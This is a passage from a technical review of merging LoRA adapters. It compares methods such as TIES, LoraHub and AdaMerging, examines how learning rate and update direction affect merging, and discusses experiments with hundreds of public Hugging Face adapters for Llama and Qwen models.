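The benefit of overtraining is less consistent. For the 2B model, the refusal rate with TIES fell from 36.0% at T* to 16.5% at 3T*. The paper gives no refusal rate for the untuned model or for the safety adapter alone, so it isn't clear how much of the adapter's training survived. TIES might partly be preserving refusals that the base model already made. The study did not test whether the merged models also refused harmless requests.

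Choosing adapters by accuracy, as a greedy soup does, can reduce safety because it may leave out the safety adapter. For the 4B model, the greedy soup's refusal rate never exceeded 23%.

### Learning rate and noise

Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, studied how the randomness of training affects merging. All their experiments trained every weight, so they are only indirect evidence about adapters. Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds noise. For stochastic gradient descent, they summarize its strength as

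noise scale = η / (B(1 − μ)),

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size, and μ is the momentum, which controls how much each step continues in the direction of earlier ones. Doubling the learning rate therefore has the same effect on this measure as halving the batch size.

One study partly trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100, finished training two copies separately, and averaged their weights. Neither the learning rate nor the batch size alone had a consistent effect on how much averaging helped. Plotted against the noise scale, however, the improvements fell roughly on one curve, which peaked at a moderate noise level. At a batch size of 128, a learning rate of 0.2 gave a median improvement of 1.2 points, while a rate of 0.01 gave 0.2 points, although the single models were about equally accurate at both rates.

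More noise also made the two copies' internal features less similar. That fits the idea that averaging works by cancelling different errors. Flatter minima are a less likely explanation, because Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss for these classifiers and found that the higher learning rates had led to sharper minima.

Models that improve most from merging can still perform worse after merging than models that improve less. When CLIP was fine-tuned on satellite images, the improvement from averaging rose almost linearly with the learning rate, but the best merged models came from a moderate rate of 0.00003. The highest rate, 0.0001, gave the largest improvement partly because its individual models were the worst before averaging.

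A moderate learning rate was also best for merging models trained on two different tasks, both of which involved classifying satellite or aerial images. At 0.00003, TIES kept 88.0% of the single models' accuracy and task arithmetic kept 85.9%. Models trained at 0.0001 merged badly with models trained at any other rate, and the best pairs had similar rates. LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate, so these numbers are not a guide to setting it. Horoi and colleagues, for example, used 0.00001 to fully fine-tune CLIP and 0.0001 to train its adapters.

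### The direction of an update

Chen and Tan (*HiP-LoRA*, 2026) argue that an adapter does the most damage when it changes the directions with the largest singular values in the pretrained matrix, because the model's general abilities depend on those directions. They test this by changing how adapters train, which gives stronger evidence than a correlation would.

Chen and Tan's method, HiP-LoRA, splits each update into two parts. One part can only strengthen or weaken the pretrained matrix along the directions with the 32 largest singular values, and training penalizes these changes, usually more heavily for larger singular values. The other part is an ordinary low-rank update that cannot change those directions. Chen and Tan trained adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on general knowledge, science, mathematics and code, then added the updates together. Ordinary adapters lost an average of 20.2 points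 in the merge, and HiP-LoRA adapters lost 5.4. When merged with TIES, ordinary adapters lost 13.8 points and HiP-LoRA adapters lost 4.7.

The HiP-LoRA adapters were also slightly more accurate on their own tasks, so learning less does not explain why they merged better. However, the penalty may have made the whole update smaller, and a fair test of whether direction matters would compare updates of equal size.

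Another comparison does not fit the explanation well. If changes in the 32 largest directions cause most of the damage, adapters that cannot change those directions at all should best preserve the model's other abilities. These adapters lowered scores on unrelated tests by 8.9 points, compared with 12.3 points for ordinary adapters and 4.9 points for HiP-LoRA, which allows limited changes in those directions.

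## Merging adapters collected from public repositories

In most experiments so far, one research group trained all the adapters, usually with the same rank, target layers and learning rate. Public repositories offer far more adapters, but different people trained them for their own purposes. Someone who downloads them often wants a model for a new task, with only a few labelled examples to guide the merge, and may not care whether the merged model can still do each adapter's original task.

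### What public adapters look like

Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B-Instruct from the Hugging Face Hub. Their ranks range from 4 to 512, with 8 and 16 the most common. Most (766) change every attention and feed-forward matrix, but 91 change only the query and value matrices. At least half of the contributors uploaded a single adapter, while one uploaded 99. Few uploads document their training data or settings.

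Liu and colleagues removed adapters with missing licences, unusual features, wrongly shaped matrices or invalid numbers. Aharon and colleagues point out that these checks cannot detect an adapter trained on a different version of the base model, because Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 have matrices of the same shape.

Aharon and colleagues searched the Hub for Llama 3.1 8B adapters and sampled 40 results. Of the 35 that loaded, 15 listed a different base model and 10 had updates close to zero. Only 6 of the 40 passed both checks, so at least four failures are unexplained. These rates apply to keyword search results, and many of the rejected adapters may work well on their own base models. Liu and colleagues selected adapters by their stated base model, so their pool probably contains fewer mismatches.

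One bad adapter can greatly reduce a merged model's accuracy. When Aharon and colleagues added a fifth adapter, trained on Llama 3, to their plain sum of four, the score on school mathematics fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. They attribute the drop to the adapter being trained on the wrong base model, but its update was also nearly three times as large as the largest of the other four, so size may be part of the reason. A quick trial would not have caught the problem, since on ten short prompts this adapter changed the model's predictions no more than sound adapters did.

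### LoraHub and AdaMerging

Adaptive merging tunes the mixing weights on data from the target task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LoraHub*, proposed it as a way to handle a new task with about five labelled examples. They trained adapters for nearly 200 tasks on the language model FLAN-T5-large, drew 20 at random, and averaged their factors with one weight wᵢ per adapter. An evolutionary search proposes sets of weights, tests them on the examples, and moves towards those with the lowest value of

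loss + α × Σ|wᵢ|,

where α controls a penalty on large weights. The search needs no gradients, so it uses much less memory than training.

These are the average scores on 27 difficult reasoning tasks:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Base model | 27.0% |
| Best single adapter, chosen on the examples | 31.7% |
| LoraHub | 34.7% |
| Base model with the examples in the prompt | 37.3% |
| New adapter trained on the examples | 37.7% |

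LoraHub trailed a newly trained adapter even with a curated pool of adapters. Its main advantage over putting the examples in the prompt was that its inputs were about a fifth as long. Much of its gain over the base model may come from learning the answer format. About 70% of the average improvement comes from three multiple-choice tasks on which the base model scored between 0% and 7%, well below guessing.

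AdaMerging has a different aim, which is to keep the skills of all the merged models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AdaMerging*, tune the weights on unlabelled test inputs by making the merged model's predictions more confident. They minimize the entropy

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the probability of each possible answer. For two answers, H is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal and 0.33 when they are 0.9 and 0.1. On their eight image tasks, low entropy went with low loss, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

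When fully fine-tuned ViT-B/32 models were merged, tuning one weight per model raised average accuracy across eight datasets only from task arithmetic's 69.1% to 71.1%. Tuning a separate weight for every layer of each model raised it to 80.1%, and training one model jointly on all eight datasets gave 88.9%. The pool contained a model for every test task, but someone with a new task can't expect to find a matching model in a public repository.

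### Results with 958 public adapters

Liu and colleagues tested adaptive merging on 62 tasks, including science questions, mathematics, tweet classification and inference in several languages. Each task came with 100 labelled examples, normally 80 for tuning and 20 for choosing when to stop. These examples are also enough to train a new adapter, so they used a rank-64 adapter trained on them as the baseline. They also tried adding this adapter to the pool.

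Their method ranks the public adapters by accuracy on the target examples and keeps the best 30. It then takes a weighted sum of their products, using gradient descent to tune a separate weight for each adapter in each matrix. They also changed the older methods so that AdaMerging learns from labelled examples and LoraHub pads adapters with zeros up to the largest rank in the pool. Padding leaves each adapter's own product unchanged, but the position of the zeros affects the cross terms between adapters. For example, when a rank-1 adapter joins a rank-2 adapter, its one inner dimension lines up with the other adapter's first if the zeros go at the end, and with the second if they go at the start.

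The base model averaged 46.7% and the new adapter alone 65.7%. The merges of 30 adapters scored:

| Method | Public adapters only | With the new adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average, random choice | 49.6% | 53.6% |
| Simple average, best on the examples | 54.3% | 57.7% |
| LoraHub | 56.3% | 66.3% |
| AdaMerging | 65.2% | 66.9% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 65.2% | 67.5% |

Public adapters can thus improve the base model a great deal, but neither of the two best methods in the table beat training a new adapter when the merge left that adapter out. When the merge included it, the best method gained 1.8 points. TIES barely changed the base model's score, even after Liu and colleagues retuned its settings for this pool.

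Simple averaging scores poorly partly because it reduces each adapter's update to a thirtieth of its strength. The good scores depend heavily on tuning the merging weights. With 32 layers, seven matrices per layer and 30 adapters, there are 6,720 of these weights. That is far fewer than the roughly 168 million parameters of the new adapter, but it is enough to learn something about a task from 80 examples. A high score therefore doesn't prove that the public adapters already contained the skill.

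Some public adapters did contain useful knowledge. When Liu and colleagues rescaled single public adapters for each task, the best improved on the base model by more than 5% in relative terms on several tasks. Few did meaningfully better than the new adapter, and some tasks had no helpful adapter at all.

### Replacing the public adapters with random numbers

To find out where the 1.8 points came from, Liu and colleagues kept the new adapter but replaced the values in the other adapters with random ones that had the same standard deviations as the original A and B matrices. After the usual tuning, the merge scored 67.2%, compared with 67.5% for real adapters. Choosing adapters at random also worked about as well as choosing them by accuracy, as long as the new adapter was in the pool.

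Almost all of the gain over the new adapter can therefore occur without any knowledge from other people's training. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging acts as regularization, meaning that it makes the new adapter less likely to overfit its few examples. They compared it with three standard ways of regularizing the new adapter's training:

| Change to the new adapter | Best average score |
|---|---|
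| None | 65.7% |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts during training | 65.9% |
| Weight decay | 65.7% |
| Smaller batches | 64.4% |
| Merging with random adapters | 67.2% |

The comparison is stronger evidence against transfer than for regularization, because none of the standard methods reproduced the gain. The gain could also come from tuning the new adapter's strength separately in each matrix. Tuning those strengths with no other adapters in the pool would show whether the random matrices help.

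The tuned weights help explain why the choice of public adapters mattered so little. Without the new adapter, the weights were spread fairly evenly, and even the public adapter that scored best on the examples got no special weight. When the new adapter was added, it received a much larger weight than any other.

### When other adapters do help

Liu and colleagues then replaced the public pool with the adapters they had trained for their own 62 tasks. For each target task, they merged its adapter with the adapters from other tasks that scored best on the target's examples. These adapters consistently helped more than the public ones, and larger pools helped slightly more than smaller ones.

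Some of the tasks are very similar. Six involve the same kind of inference in different languages, for example, and several others are about mathematics. To test how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues merged ten adapters at a time but left out the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most helpful ones from other tasks. The benefit shrank steadily as they left out more, almost to the level of random adapters.

The study's best evidence that relevance matters comes from removing the most relevant in-house adapters. The remaining adapters had the same rank, target layers and training recipe as the ones removed, so a shared recipe was not enough to make an adapter useful.

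### A second base model and a smaller set of examples

Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 1,956 public adapters, and again with ten examples per task. The last two columns give the scores of their own merging method:

| Setting | Base model | New adapter | Public adapters only | With the new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 100 examples | 46.7% | 65.7% | 65.2% | 67.5% |
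| Qwen, 100 examples | 57.8% | 66.8% | 65.7% | 68.1% |
| 10 examples | 57.8% as printed | 54.6% | 57.8% | 56.6% |

The Qwen results closely match those of the first experiment. The best merge beat the new adapter by 1.3 points, and random adapters did about as well as carefully chosen ones. AdaMerging and LoraHub did worse than before, scoring 63.9% and 63.6% even with the new adapter in the pool.

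The ten-example results are harder to interpret because the base model's score is identical to Qwen's, although the experiment appears to use Llama. The score was probably copied by mistake. π-Tuning, which trains the adapters and their weights together, scored 54.6% with ten examples. That is close to its usual level on Llama, allowing for the smaller dataset, but it scored only 25.3% on Qwen with 100 examples. If the base is Llama, its true score is 46.7%, and merging public adapters beat both the base model and the new adapter. If it is Qwen, merging did no better than the base model.

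Either way, public adapters beat random ones in this setting, and adding the new adapter no longer helped consistently. Transfer may therefore matter most when there are too few examples to train a good adapter, the situation LoraHub was designed for. But with so few examples it is also harder to tell which public adapters are useful, and the tuned weights can overfit.

### Irrelevant skills or incompatible weights

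Liu and colleagues leave open two explanations for the weak results with public adapters. A better selection method might find useful adapters in the pool, or differences in training might make public adapters incompatible with the new one. Only the second explanation concerns linear mode connectivity, but they measured accuracy on the target tasks, not loss barriers. Their best merges also don't lie on a straight line between adapters, because each matrix has its own merging weights, which need not sum to one. The scores are therefore no evidence for or against a loss barrier between two adapters.

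Other work gives some support to the first explanation. Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, tested adapter reuse on questions that require combining facts learned by different adapters. Averaging the adapters or selecting among them often failed, especially when the facts were rare in pretraining. Reuse could succeed when the training sets shared a way of solving problems, such as a reasoning pattern or reusable code. This fits the in-house results, where adapters for closely related tasks helped most.

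Dhasade, Kermarrec and colleagues (2026), in *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations*, report more success with adapters from public repositories. They gathered over 1,500 adapters for Llama 2 and used small labelled datasets to find the best one for each known task. For each new question, their system finds the most similar tasks and mixes the outputs of the corresponding adapters within each layer. This public pool performed competitively with 48 adapters they trained for the benchmark's own tasks. Within a layer, mixing outputs is the same as product averaging, so their method is a merge whose mixing weights change with every question.

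The two studies are compatible because Dhasade and colleagues looked for adapters that suit common language tasks, whereas Liu and colleagues asked whether public adapters add anything to one trained on the target task. The success with the larger pool suggests that careful selection can find good public adapters, at least for common tasks.

The evidence for incompatible weights is weaker. *LoRASpace* (2026) examined the 20 most-downloaded community adapters for the image generator SDXL. On average, only 35% of an adapter's squared size lay in the directions used by a curated pool of adapters, compared with at least 99.9% for the pool's own members. The members' high figure is expected because they define those directions, and adapters that use different directions don't necessarily interfere.

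Zhou and Zhang (2026) argue in *SCALE-LoRA* that even relevant adapters can have incompatible updates. They selected adapters from a curated pool of 97 for FLAN-T5-large and, keeping that selection fixed, reduced the overlap between the updates before adding them. This gave only a small improvement, so overlap was probably not the main obstacle in that pool. Adapters from unrelated contributors, however, could differ in more harmful ways.

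The in-house experiment could be extended to separate the two explanations. Researchers could train several adapters for each of several closely related tasks, varying the rank, learning rate and target layers, and merge each with the target task's own adapter. If merging still helped, differences in training would be an unlikely explanation for the public adapters' poor results. If it did not, measuring the loss along the product path between each pair would show whether a barrier was responsible.
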